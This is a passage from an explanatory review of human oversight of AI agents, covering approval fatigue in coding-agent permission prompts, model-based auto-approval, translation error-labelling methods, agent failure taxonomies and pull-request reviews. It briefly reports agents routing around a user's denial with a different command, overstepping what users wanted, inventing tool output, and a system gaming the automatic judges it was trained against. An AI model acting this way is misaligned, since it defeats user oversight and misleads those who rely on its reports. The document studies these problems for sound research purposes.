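The researchers tested eight models with the original material and with a map that grouped related pieces of evidence and linked each to its source. On the real sessions, the map helped every model find relevant evidence more often. The best two found at least one of the right pieces in 61% of sessions, up from 55%. Working out which decision the user would object to was harder. The highest score was 0.52 out of 1 with the map and 0.51 without it.

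Like Magentic-UI's users, the models had trouble with long traces. Without the map, three of the models found relevant evidence in an average of 67% of the shortest third of sessions and 42% of the longest third.

An answer key made from the user's objections can't include decisions the user never noticed. The changes planted in the second part cover some of that gap, and the best model scored 0.73 for explaining what had changed in them.

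Sun and colleagues also connected their system to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for five research tasks. In each task, Codex disclosed the main problem only when it used the system. In one, it had a higher test score because examples derived from the validation data had entered the training set. With the system, Codex disclosed this and kept the earlier version. However, five selected cases are more a demonstration than a test, and the benchmark scores only the models. It is not yet known whether people would give better verdicts with these warnings, and the green ticks are a reason for caution.

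### Approving requests all day

Most verdicts on coding agents are much quicker than any of these. An agent asks to run a command, and the user clicks to allow or deny it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of such requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported 97%.

The rise could mean that the agent improved or that users paid less attention. An approval rate fits both explanations, as two invented groups of reviewers show. Neither group ever rejects a good request:

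| Out of 1,000 requests | Reviewers who catch 90% of bad requests | Reviewers who catch 13.6% |
|---|---|---|
| Bad requests | 33 | 221 |
| Bad requests rejected | 30 | 30 |
| Bad requests approved | 3 | 191 |
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |

In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, a research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding task without telling them what the study was measuring. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of testers who saw the command early in a session blocked it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

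A better agent can't explain that fall, because the commands were dangerous whenever they appeared. The problem is usually called approval fatigue, in which people who answer many requests stop paying close attention to them. Still, the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose files are at risk. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people.

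Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, according to Anthropic. A plan gives them more to think about than a single command, and rejecting it can change the whole task. But users may also reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, so 39% is not the error rate of Claude's plans.

A single command can be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval request contained too little information. For example, approving "python3 setup.py" lets the agent run anything in that script, though the command looks routine. An auditor would have the same problem with a feedback record that stores only the command.

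Refusals can mislead as well. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide on permissions, points out that agents look for another route after a refusal. For example, a user might deny one command to delete a folder, and the agent might delete it a minute later with a different command. The record therefore needs to include what the user objected to, or the agent may treat "deny" as an objection only to the method.

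### How experience changes oversight

Experienced Claude Code users let it run without asking for approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for new users, according to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also found that experienced users interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

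An approval rate leaves out both of these changes, because sessions without permission requests add nothing to the count and an interruption isn't a response to a request. A company that tracked only approvals would know least about its heaviest users. Recording interruptions could fill the gap, but each record would need to include the user's reason, because a user may stop an agent to correct it or to add a detail.

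Many users have also turned off part of the review in advance. Anthropic reports that 62% of users have at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns against interpreting repeated approval as growing trust, since users may approve out of habit, fatigue or pressure to finish. The design of buttons such as "approve and remember" treats approval as a sign of trust.

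Few teams could check which view is right for their own developers. In a survey for *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), only 20% of developers logged or audited what their agents did. The study recommends reviewing an agent's actions separately from its code. A clean set of code changes wouldn't show whether the agent had also sent a file to an outside server.

### Fewer and weightier reviews

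The most direct remedy for fatigue is to ask people less often. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) describes two hypothetical systems that guard the same coding agent. One sends its reviewer five actions a day, and the other sends five hundred. The first reviewer has time to read each request, while the second is approving out of habit by the three-hundredth harmless one and misses a malicious one.

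Anthropic's experiment only partly supports the idea of interrupting reviewers less often. Testers early in a session caught more than three times as many dangerous commands as those who had already answered 50 requests, but even early in a session they missed about five in six. Fewer interruptions might help more if each one also gave the reviewer something worth examining.

Anthropic's solution is auto mode, in which a language model checks risky actions in place of the user. It became the default for many Claude Code users in August 2026. In the experiment, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. The testers blocked only six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%.

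Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the sessions may have differed in other ways. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that can run unattended for hours.

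The checking model reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, but Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent couldn't use them to persuade the model to approve a command. Human reviewers usually see the explanation alongside the work, and Magentic-UI's users trusted wrong answers partly because the process sounded reasonable. The shop in the refund example could apply the same idea by showing reviewers the receipt and the amount before the agent's reasoning.

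Auto mode also let through 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, in tests Anthropic ran in March. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For instance, it might treat "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite a shared project's history. Approvals linked to an exact action could make this mistake less likely, because the model would infer less from loose remarks. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

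Adopting auto mode also changes a team's feedback records. People will answer fewer requests, and many of those will come from unusual sessions, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. A lower approval rate afterwards wouldn't necessarily mean the agent had become worse.

Grouping requests also reduces their number. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all the changes together. This suits work that someone can undo, such as edits to a file, but a refund needs approval before the money is sent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* proposes sorting actions by risk, so that some proceed automatically, some need approval and some are never allowed. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission written in advance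 may not fit the situation in which the agent later uses it.

### Who reviews, and for how long

Other remedies change the reviewer's job. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's. In the refund case, the reviewer would read the receipt and type $79.99 before seeing the draft for $129.99. The mismatch would be obvious, and the agent's draft couldn't have influenced the reviewer's answer. The shop would pay for much of the work twice, though, so this makes most sense for large payments or a random sample. Mitchell and colleagues also cite early evidence that users prefer systems that don't slow them down in this way.

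They also propose breaks, shifts and rotation between tasks. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to limit session length, but the experiment didn't test whether breaks restore attention. In the coding study, people seemed to lose their extra caution after a single correct task. If that result holds up, rotating reviewers every few hours would be too slow to prevent this loss of caution, and planting occasional faults might work better.

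Another proposal is to use reviewers who don't benefit when the work is approved. A developer who approves Claude's commands usually wants the task finished, and every refusal delays it. A colleague has less reason to hurry but also knows less about what the developer wanted. None of the experiments here isolates the effect of having a stake in the outcome. In Kenya, the panel had no stake in the consultations, but its members also differed from the officers in having more training and not treating the patients.

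Separation doesn't require a second person to approve every action. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight, which means correcting single outputs, from systemic oversight, which means looking for patterns and changing the system. They also warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. A developer who has to approve hundreds of opaque commands a day is in roughly that position.

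Systemic oversight could use verdicts from both kinds of reviewer. The shop might keep its ordinary refund reviews and have an accountant from outside the refund team judge a random sample again each month, without seeing the first verdict. The shop would learn about both its reviewers and its agent from the cases where the two verdicts disagree. The Kenyan clinics could do this only after six physicians had reviewed 1,000 alerts.

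## Typed error labels compared with overall ratings

In machine translation, researchers can compare detailed error labels directly with overall ratings by reviewing the same translations both ways. An overall rating is still a very short form, with a number in a fixed field, so the results don't show how either method compares with free comments.

Most of the data come from WMT, an annual conference on machine translation. Teams enter systems that all translate the same texts, and people judge the results.

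### How MQM turns errors into a score

In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a reviewer highlights each error in a translation, then chooses a type (such as mistranslation or grammar) and a severity. Major errors are real mistakes, minor ones are small imperfections, and neutral marks record a personal preference.

Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, proposed a standard set of weights, which *REBEAL* (2026) still uses to analyse WMT data. The penalty is 5 points for a major error, 1 for a minor error (0.1 if it is a punctuation error) and 0 for a neutral mark.

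Suppose a shop's German message is "Bitte schicken Sie beide Pakete bis Montag zurück." It means "Please return both parcels by Monday." A system translates it as "Please return both parcel on Monday", without a full stop. A reviewer might mark three errors:

| Marked text | Type | Severity | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| "on" | Accuracy: mistranslation | Major | 5 |
| "parcel" | Fluency: grammar | Minor | 1 |
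| Missing full stop | Fluency: punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 6.1 |

Scores range from 0 for a perfect passage to 25 for the worst, and text too garbled for reviewers to mark individual errors also scores 25. If a second reviewer marked "on" as a minor error, that reviewer's total would be 2.1 and the average would be 4.1. The score therefore depends heavily on one choice between "major" and "minor".

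Freitag and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors and chose 5 because it best balanced stable rankings with the ability to tell systems apart. The weights don't measure harm, so a wrong deadline gets the same 5-point penalty whether it delays a parcel or a court filing.

### Better forms or better reviewers?

Freitag and colleagues re-evaluated translations from the 2020 WMT competition using MQM. The study is still useful, though the systems are long out of date, because it compared four combinations of rating method and reviewer. The original WMT ratings, on a scale from 0 to 100, came from crowd workers for Chinese to English and from a mix of researchers and translators for English to German. The researchers then collected ratings from 0 to 6 from both crowd workers and professional translators, and MQM labels from a separate group of professionals.

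They compared ten translations for each language pair, including some by humans. These four moved the most or show the pattern best:

| Translation | Rank in original WMT ratings | Crowd workers, 0 to 6 | Professionals, 0 to 6 | Professionals, MQM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human paraphrase, English to German | 10 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Second human translation, Chinese to English | 9 | 7 | 2 | 2 |
| DiDi's system, Chinese to English | 2 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
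| THUNLP's system, Chinese to English | 8 | 1 | 7 | 7 |

The rankings in the first and last columns differ, and for Chinese to English they are negatively correlated. Both the form and the reviewers changed between these columns. Professionals who used the simple scale produced almost the same ranking as those who used MQM, so most of the difference came from the reviewers' expertise rather than the typed labels. Freitag and colleagues suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because they are easier to rate, which would explain the low rank of the paraphrase.

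Freitag and colleagues also argue that MQM is better at separating systems of similar quality, but their example is weaker than it looks because the MQM scale is much longer than the rating scale. DiDi's and Tencent's systems are 0.04 points apart in the professionals' ratings and 0.29 points apart under MQM. As a share of the distance between the best and worst translations, the gap is 9% with ratings and 12% with MQM.

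The two forms agreed less about single passages, with a correlation of only about 0.5. This matters for feedback records because each verdict concerns one piece of work. The study can't show which form was right about those passages because it treats MQM as the standard.

Typed labels are most clearly useful for diagnosing errors. In English-to-German translation, machine translations lost 4.3 times as many points to mistranslation as human ones, but only 0.4 times as many to added content. A developer can use this breakdown to decide what to fix, whereas an overall rating such as 4 out of 6 shows that there are problems but not which kinds.

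### Marking errors without naming them

In Error Span Annotation (ESA), the reviewer marks each error as major or minor, without labeling its type, then scores the passage from 0 to 100 with the marks still visible. Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Error Span Annotation*, using English-to-German translations from 12 systems and one human translation from the 2023 competition. Bilingual speakers and translators used ESA, while experienced MQM annotators used MQM. The researchers compared both groups' annotations with an independent set of MQM labels from WMT.

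The ESA and MQM groups each put 74 of the 78 pairs of translations in the same order as the independent labels did. WMT's own overall ratings matched the labels on clearly fewer pairs. A typical ESA annotator took 34 seconds per passage and a typical MQM annotator took 49, and the MQM experts cost twice as much per hour. The ESA group had less specialised training, so its success can't be the result of better reviewers. The error types did not measurably improve the ranking of translation systems.

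Marking errors still seems to help reviewers reach a sound overall judgment. When the researchers calculated scores from the marks alone instead of using ESA's final scores, the ranking got worse. A shop could likewise ask reviewers to highlight the wrong part of a refund draft before they choose a verdict.

The study also found that detailed labels are hard to reproduce. When MQM annotators reviewed the same passages again two months later, they marked overlapping text in only 29% of cases, and gave it the same severity and detailed type in 8.4%. Error counts also varied between teams. WMT's annotators averaged 3.37 errors per passage, while the researchers' own MQM group averaged 0.53 on the same passages. An organisation that changed its review team could see its error count change sixfold even if the work stayed the same.

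To test whether annotators were paying attention, the researchers replaced part of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense." Annotators using MQM, the longer form, marked the random words in 76% of cases, compared with 56% for those using ESA. But ESA annotators scored the damaged version below the original more often, in 86% of cases compared with 78% for MQM. WMT has also planted errors in its MQM campaigns, and *REBEAL* removes them before counting.

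A newer version of ESA shows several translations side by side. *Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) first tested clearer guidelines, a tutorial and a description of what each range of scores means, without the side-by-side display. With these changes, the average disagreement between annotators fell from 15.9 to 13.4 points on a 100-point scale, though each passage took about 11% longer. In a larger experiment with professional translators, showing three translations at once instead of one cut the time per passage from 78 to 54 seconds and the disagreement from 20 to 17 points.

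Zouhar and colleagues conclude that the side-by-side version is both faster and better. But annotators also marked fewer errors with it, 1.5 per passage instead of 1.9, and gave all ten translations higher average scores. They may have become more consistent partly by overlooking more errors, and planting errors in the translations would have helped check this.

WMT has largely adopted these shorter forms. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that annotators used ESA for 14 of the 16 language pairs and MQM for the other two. The organisers stopped planting nonsense translations, which they considered costly and unreliable. Instead, they had every annotator for a language complete one identical task to estimate individual bias. On those tasks, the correlation between annotators ranged from 0.17 for English to Maasai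 to 0.96 for English to Egyptian Arabic. Neither working speed nor the number of marked errors predicted this correlation, so a manager couldn't use them to identify consistent reviewers.

WMT (2026) planned side-by-side human evaluation of nearly all systems submitted for 2026. *In the Blind* (2026) reports that the resulting data contain 561,481 marked errors and that the error-type field is empty for all of them. Leaving out types makes sense for a competition, whose main purpose is to rank systems. A team repairing its agent would lose the information it needs most, though it could add types to a sample of the marked errors later.

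### Labelled traces of agents' work

Researchers have built similar lists of error types for agents. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied systems in which several agents with different roles work together. They read 150 traces with expert annotators and grouped the problems into a list of 14 failure modes called MAST. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) covers single agents as well. It uses a list based largely on earlier research, which also includes technical faults outside the language model.

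| List | Group | Example |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | System design | An agent repeats a step it has already finished |
| MAST | Misalignment between agents | One agent ignores another's findings |
| MAST | Task verification | Agents stop without properly checking the result |
| TRAIL | Reasoning | An agent invents the output of a tool |
| TRAIL | System execution | A service rejects the agent's login |
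| TRAIL | Planning and coordination | An agent forgets an earlier instruction |

The experts who labelled traces for MAST reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.88. Kappa compares the observed agreement *p*ₒ with *p*ₑ, the agreement expected if each reviewer used the labels as often as before but at random:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Suppose two reviewers check 100 refund drafts for calculation errors. Both say "error" for 10 drafts and "no error" for 80. Each also says "error" for five drafts where the other says "no error". They agree on 90 drafts, so *p*ₒ is 0.90. Each says "error" 15% of the time, so by chance they would agree on 0.15² + 0.85², or 74.5%, of the drafts. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

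Now suppose each reviewer marks five drafts, but never the same ones. They still agree on 90 of the 100, all of them drafts that neither marked. Agreement expected by chance is 90.5%, so kappa is about −0.05. When errors are rare, percent agreement can therefore make reviewers look consistent even if they never find the same error.

MAST's kappa of 0.88 is very high, but it comes from experts who worked closely with the list while it was being developed. Newcomers would probably agree less. *Repair or Resample?* (2026) describes a stricter test on 536 failures of multi-agent systems. Three trained annotators labelled each case separately. A fourth then studied the trace and all three answers before deciding on the types of failure, the main type and the step where it occurred. All three original annotators had matched the final answer exactly in 35% of cases, and none had in 19%. In 16 cases,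 the fourth annotator removed a type that all three had chosen, which a majority vote would have kept.

Most of MAST's larger dataset has no human labels. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), a language model labelled its 1,642 traces. *Aegis* (2025) cites a kappa of 0.77 between the model and human annotators, which is good agreement but leaves room for systematic mistakes. *Aegis* avoids some of this problem by planting errors of known types in agents' work, and its labels agreed with human experts at a kappa of 0.81.

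Human checks of model-written labels can also miss many failures. *MASIF* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Pro to label failures in 1,828 traces, many of them from MAST. Two people then audited 45 traces and found 21 failures that the model had missed, but only five were found by both. The small overlap suggests that they missed others. If each person had found 13 and their searches were independent, the usual estimate would be that the model missed 13 × 13 / 5, or about 34, failures in those traces, including the 21 found.

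### What TRAIL's labels show

TRAIL contains 148 traces of agents that answer research questions or fix software. Four annotators with experience in software engineering found 841 errors. Each label records the step, the error type, the impact, a quotation as evidence and a free-text description. This format is close to the record in the refund example, which also has both a code and a comment.

The error types are more useful than a pass rate would be. Badly formatted output and failure to follow instructions made up 42% of the errors. Technical faults were rare, but some are hard for an agent to recover from. These proportions wouldn't apply to agents in general, because Deshpande and colleagues gave the software agent extra restrictions to provoke more errors.

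TRAIL reports high agreement between annotators but doesn't calculate kappa. Its evidence is that reviewers changed the labels on about 5% of the 1,141 steps they checked. This overstates the agreement, partly because the reviewers were checking existing labels, which may have influenced them. Also, about 71% of the steps in TRAIL contained no error, so many were easy to agree on. If the checked steps were typical, about 330 had errors, and the roughly 62 changes could have affected almost a fifth of those.

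The labels also took nearly two hours per trace, including checks. Models could do the work with less human time, but the best model tested in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched both the type and the location for only 18% of errors on the research questions and 5% on the software tasks. Those models are now old, but *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that in newer tests, models could sometimes recognise a broad category but still had trouble tracing an error to a particular turn or deciding whether a later reply had repaired it.

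TRAIL also asked models for overall ratings, and the models ranked differently on these than on finding errors. On the research questions, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with human ratings, although it correctly identified the type and location of fewer than 5% of the errors. Gemini 2.5 Pro was much better at finding errors, but its ratings had a correlation of only 0.46. A judge's overall ratings can therefore agree well with human ratings even when the judge is of little use to a developer who needs to know what went wrong.

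The list of error types may cause part of the difficulty. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026), a successor to MAST, has models propose error types from a system's traces. It accepts a list only if independent annotators can apply it consistently to new traces. The resulting types recovered TRAIL's expert labels better than TRAIL's own list did. This approach is a promising answer to the problem hospitals had with generic menus of reasons, but a team that regenerates its list will have to map the old types to the new ones.

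### Tuning automated judges on human labels

Once a team has human labels, it can use them to improve an automated judge. Programs such as MLflow already keep a judge's original score alongside the human correction, so the raw material is easy to collect. A careful procedure would be:

1. Two reviewers label the same sample of work separately. Their kappa shows how consistent the labels are.
2. The team sets aside part of the sample for a final test. All versions of the same task go into the same part, so that the judge can't learn the test answers from a near copy.
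3. The judge labels the other part, and the team compares its answers with the human ones for each error type.
4. Someone reads the disagreements and decides who was right. Where the judge was right, the team adds a correction to the human record.
5. The team rewrites the judge's instructions, adds examples to them, or trains the judge on the labels.
6. The new judge labels the part that the team set aside. The team measures its sensitivity and false rejection rate, which it can then use to correct the judge's totals.

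Rewriting instructions can improve agreement a lot. In the Stanford study of hospital comments, a clearer prompt alone raised a model's kappa from 0.42 to 0.73 for one set of categories.

*North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a translation model from the company Cohere, says that an error detector trained only on human labels was barely better than the baseline. The report suggests that inconsistent annotation may be the cause, which is plausible because MQM annotators rarely repeated their own labels. Cohere used labels from a strong automated judge instead.

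Human labels can also help a team choose between judges without training any of them. *Beyond Prompts* (2026) used expert labels to compare many designs for translation judges. The best design matched experts at finding errors, for about a twentieth of the cost.

### Copying the reviewers' mistakes

A judge that learns from verdicts also learns from incorrect verdicts. In the refund example, it would learn from record 101 that refunding the list price of a sale item is acceptable.

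Agreement with reviewers can even favour a worse judge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 refund drafts are faulty, and reviewers reject 20 of those and nothing else. One judge copies the reviewers exactly. Another rejects the same 20 drafts plus 25 faulty ones that the reviewers missed:

| | Judge that copies reviewers | Better judge |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty drafts rejected | 20 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
| Sound drafts rejected | 0 | 0 |
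| Apparent false alarms, according to the records | 0 | 25 |
| Kappa with reviewers | 1.00 | 0.60 |

A team that picked the judge with the higher kappa would miss 30 faults instead of 5, so someone has to read the disagreements before anyone changes the judge.

The same thing happened with translation. Freitag and colleagues compared automatic scoring programs with two sets of human judgments of the same English-to-German translations. The programs' scores had an average correlation of 0.54 with the original WMT ratings and 0.88 with the professionals' MQM labels, so the programs were better than the original ratings had made them seem.

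When the researchers added human translations to the comparison, however, a related measure of the programs' agreement with MQM fell from 0.64 to 0.12, because their scores didn't reflect how much better the professionals considered the human work. Good agreement on familiar output may not carry over to a new agent that works differently.

An automatic judge can also become less reliable when developers train a system to score well with it. In 2025, a translation system called Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in WMT's automatic ranking for every language pair but one. Human reviewers ranked it much lower for several pairs. For English to Icelandic, they put it fifth, with a score of 63, compared with 78 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 88 for a human translation. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues suggest that the rankings may differ because the system's developers used automatic judges as the reward in training.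 Some of those judges were closely related to the ones used in the automatic ranking.

Labels can pass through several such stages. *ToMAS* (2026) turned some of the traces labeled in MAST's dataset as failures between agents into 39 test questions, then used the questions as rewards in a small training experiment. The conversion included further checks, but a mistake in an early label could still affect the reward without anyone seeing the original trace.

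### Forms compared with free comments

None of these studies compared a group reviewing an agent's work on a structured form with a group using an empty comment box. MQM, ESA and the overall ratings all have fixed fields. TRAIL's annotators used codes and comments together, so their labels can't show how well either would have worked alone. The hospital study of angry comments didn't test codes.

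In a fairly simple direct test, researchers could plant faults in agents' traces and randomly assign reviewers to use only comments, only a form, or both. They would measure reviewers' sensitivity, false rejections and time. They would then give the records to developers who didn't know what the faults were, and count how many faults the developers could repair. The repair stage matters because a form could produce tidier statistics while leaving out the detail needed for a repair.

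Such a test would need more data than most studies of oversight have collected. For the test to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in sensitivity from 40% to 55%, each group would have to review about 170 planted faults, or more if the same people reviewed many of them. The comparison of interfaces for Magentic-UI had 24 wrong answers in each condition.

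## Code reviews of AI agents' work as an evaluation

Many software projects review code before using it, so they already collect large numbers of verdicts on agents' work. A developer proposes changes by submitting a pull request, which contains the changes and a description. A maintainer, who has authority over the project, can merge the pull request, close it without merging, or request changes to it. These responses correspond roughly to accept, reject and qualify. Each response also applies to an exact version of the code, because Git, the software that stores the code, identifies every version by a hash of its contents.

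### One request from opening to merge

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a task from a C++ project that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write one function for printing warnings and use it throughout the code. Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time, used the new function for the first line of a long warning but printed the other lines the old way. Users would see no difference, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, only the first line would go there.

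Suppose an agent submits this code as a pull request:

| Step | Event | Human verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent opens the request with version A | None |
| 2 | Version A passes the automated tests | None |
| 3 | The maintainer requests changes: "Use the new function for every line" | Qualify, on version A |
| 4 | The agent submits version B | None on version B |
| 5 | The maintainer approves version B and merges it | Accept, on version B |

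The project now has a reviewer, a time, an exact version and a comment for each verdict, which is most of what the refund schema requires. It mainly lacks a reason code. The maintainer could also have closed the request at step 3 without commenting, perhaps because a colleague had already fixed the problem.

Research on pull requests often uses only the final status. For instance, *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) counts merged requests as accepted and closed ones as rejected. That rule would count the example as a plain success, which is the same problem as with Airflow's final statuses.

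### Acceptance rates in the AIDev collection

Most of this research draws on AIDev, a dataset of pull requests by five coding agents: OpenAI Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code. According to *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), the curated part of AIDev contains 33,596 pull requests to 2,807 projects, each with more than 100 GitHub stars. AIDev first appeared in 2025, so many of the pull requests come from models that are now old.

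Acceptance depends heavily on the task. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) gives these rates:

| Task | Share merged |
|---|---|
| Chores, such as routine upkeep | 84.0% |
| Documentation | 82.1% |
| New features | 66.1% |
| Performance improvements | 55.4% |

Agents may be better at documentation than at new features, but maintainers may also review documentation less strictly, and the merge rate can't distinguish between these explanations.

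Rates for a single agent are even less certain. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* reports that maintainers merged 68.0% of Copilot's pull requests, while *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (2026) reports 45%, also using AIDev data. The gap could come from whether the studies counted open requests. If maintainers had merged 45 of 100 requests, closed 21 and not yet decided on 34, the rate would be 45% of all requests and 68% of decided ones. The studies may also have weighted tasks differently. Both report a much higher rate for Codex than for Copilot.

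*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), which summarises the research on AIDev, reports that maintainers of popular projects accept agents' pull requests less often than human ones. It also cites a comparison in which Claude Code's pull requests fared worse than human-written ones from the same authors to the same projects. The second result is more convincing because differences between developers can't explain it.

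### Requests that closed for other reasons

A pull request closed without being merged can look like a rejection of the agent's work even if nobody judged that work. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) draws on 11,048 closed pull requests to projects with at least 500 stars, and 39% of those requests were not merged. The researchers read 353 of the unmerged requests and attributed 35.7% to failures by the agent and 31.2% to the project's workflow. They found no visible reason for the other 33.1%.

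If those shares hold for the whole collection, agent failures explain about 14% of all closed requests. Counting every unexplained closure as a failure too would raise that to 27%, still well below the 39% that a simple count of closures gives. (None of these figures includes faults in the requests that maintainers merged.)

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) sorted 600 unmerged pull requests by hand. In the largest group, no person had meaningfully responded before the request closed. Another 31% had a problem with the request itself, such as duplicating another one, and some were titled "testing DO NOT MERGE". Only 22% had problems with the code. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) studied 326 unmerged bug fixes. Maintainers had rejected 4.9% after a review and revisions, while software had closed 9.2% after a long period of inactivity.

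The share of closed requests that lack an explanation varies widely between studies. It is 4.0% among those 326 bug fixes, 33.1% among the 353 requests above, and 64.1% (59 of 92 requests by Claude Code) in *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025). The samples differ, and the rules for what counts as an explanation probably do too. A researcher who finds another request that fixed the same bug can infer a reason that nobody wrote down.

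Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if maintainers chose a reason from a short menu when closing a pull request. "Duplicate", "no longer needed", "no time to review" and "problem with the code" would cover many cases, and the comment field could hold the rest. Judging by hospital menus, the list should probably be kept short, and some maintainers would still click whichever option came first.

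### Projects with different standards

Even a considered verdict depends on who gives it. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines agents' attempts to make software faster, and groups them by how often the project had merged agents' requests before:

| Agents' earlier requests that the project had merged | New performance fixes merged |
|---|---|
| 40% or less | 33% |
| Between 40% and 90% | 57% |
| More than 90% | 84% |

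The project's history mattered more to whether a fix was accepted than any property of the fix that the study measured. For example, the share of deleted lines was strongly related to acceptance in projects that decided case by case, but not in those that rarely merged agents' work. If a project rejects nearly all agents' work, a rejection provides little information about the fix.

This can badly distort a comparison of agents. Suppose two equally good agents each submit 100 performance fixes. One sends 80 to projects in the bottom row and 20 to projects in the top row, and the other does the reverse. At the rates above, maintainers would merge about 74 fixes from the first agent and 43 from the second. A fair trust score would compare agents within the same project.

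Merge rates were also higher in projects with more experience of the agent. Projects new to an agent merged 37% of its fixes, compared with 70% in projects that had already merged at least 20 of its requests. Maintainers may have learned to trust the agent, or developers may have kept using it where it worked well.

### Why passing tests wasn't enough

The best-known test of coding agents, SWE-bench Verified, is also built from pull requests, but it judges the agent's code with automated tests instead of a maintainer's review. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real problem in one of 12 Python projects. The agent gets the old code and a description of the problem, and writes a fix. It succeeds if its code passes tests based on the original human fix and doesn't break anything that worked before.

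METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, asked whether maintainers would merge the code that passed. In 2026, four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 agent-written changes without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. For each change, they filled in something close to a structured feedback record, choosing "accept" or "request changes", picking a main reason (the fix didn't work, it broke other code, or the code was of poor quality), rating their confidence and adding comments.

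METR also had the maintainers review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68%. If the original merges were right, the false rejection rate was 32%, though many of the objections seem to have been minor. The maintainers rated about 85% of the changes at least 80% of the way to being ready. They worked without the automated checks they normally have.

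To allow for this strictness, METR divided each acceptance rate by 0.68, so a model whose changes maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After the adjustment, maintainers still wouldn't have merged roughly half of the agents' changes that passed the tests, so test scores can differ widely from maintainers' verdicts. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the figure doesn't describe current agents. The agents also couldn't revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would.

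Some correct fixes also failed the tests. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 tasks. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In one task, the tests required a function called get_annotation, a name the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. OpenAI had picked tasks that one of its models often failed, so the share of flawed tasks across all 500 is probably lower. The roughly 82 flawed tasks in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark.

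Some of the answers had also been in models' training data. GPT-5.2 could reproduce an original fix from a fragment of the task description, and models from Anthropic and Google reproduced details of other tasks. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected exposure to the test, and stopped reporting scores on it. It recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead, but later estimated in an audit that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too.

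### Writing down what a maintainer would merge

FrontierCode, from Cognition, the company that makes Devin, tries to turn a maintainer's judgment into a test that software can run. The first version appeared in June 2026 with 150 tasks from 36 projects. Maintainers of those projects wrote the tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each, and broke their own standards down into separate criteria:

| What the maintainer wants | How FrontierCode checks it |
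|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | Tests, which a language model may adapt to the names the agent chose |
| The project still builds and meets its formatting rules | Commands that must finish without an error |
| The agent's own tests are useful | They must fail on the old, faulty code |
| The change stays within its task | Limits on which files and how many lines it touches, sometimes with a language model's judgment |
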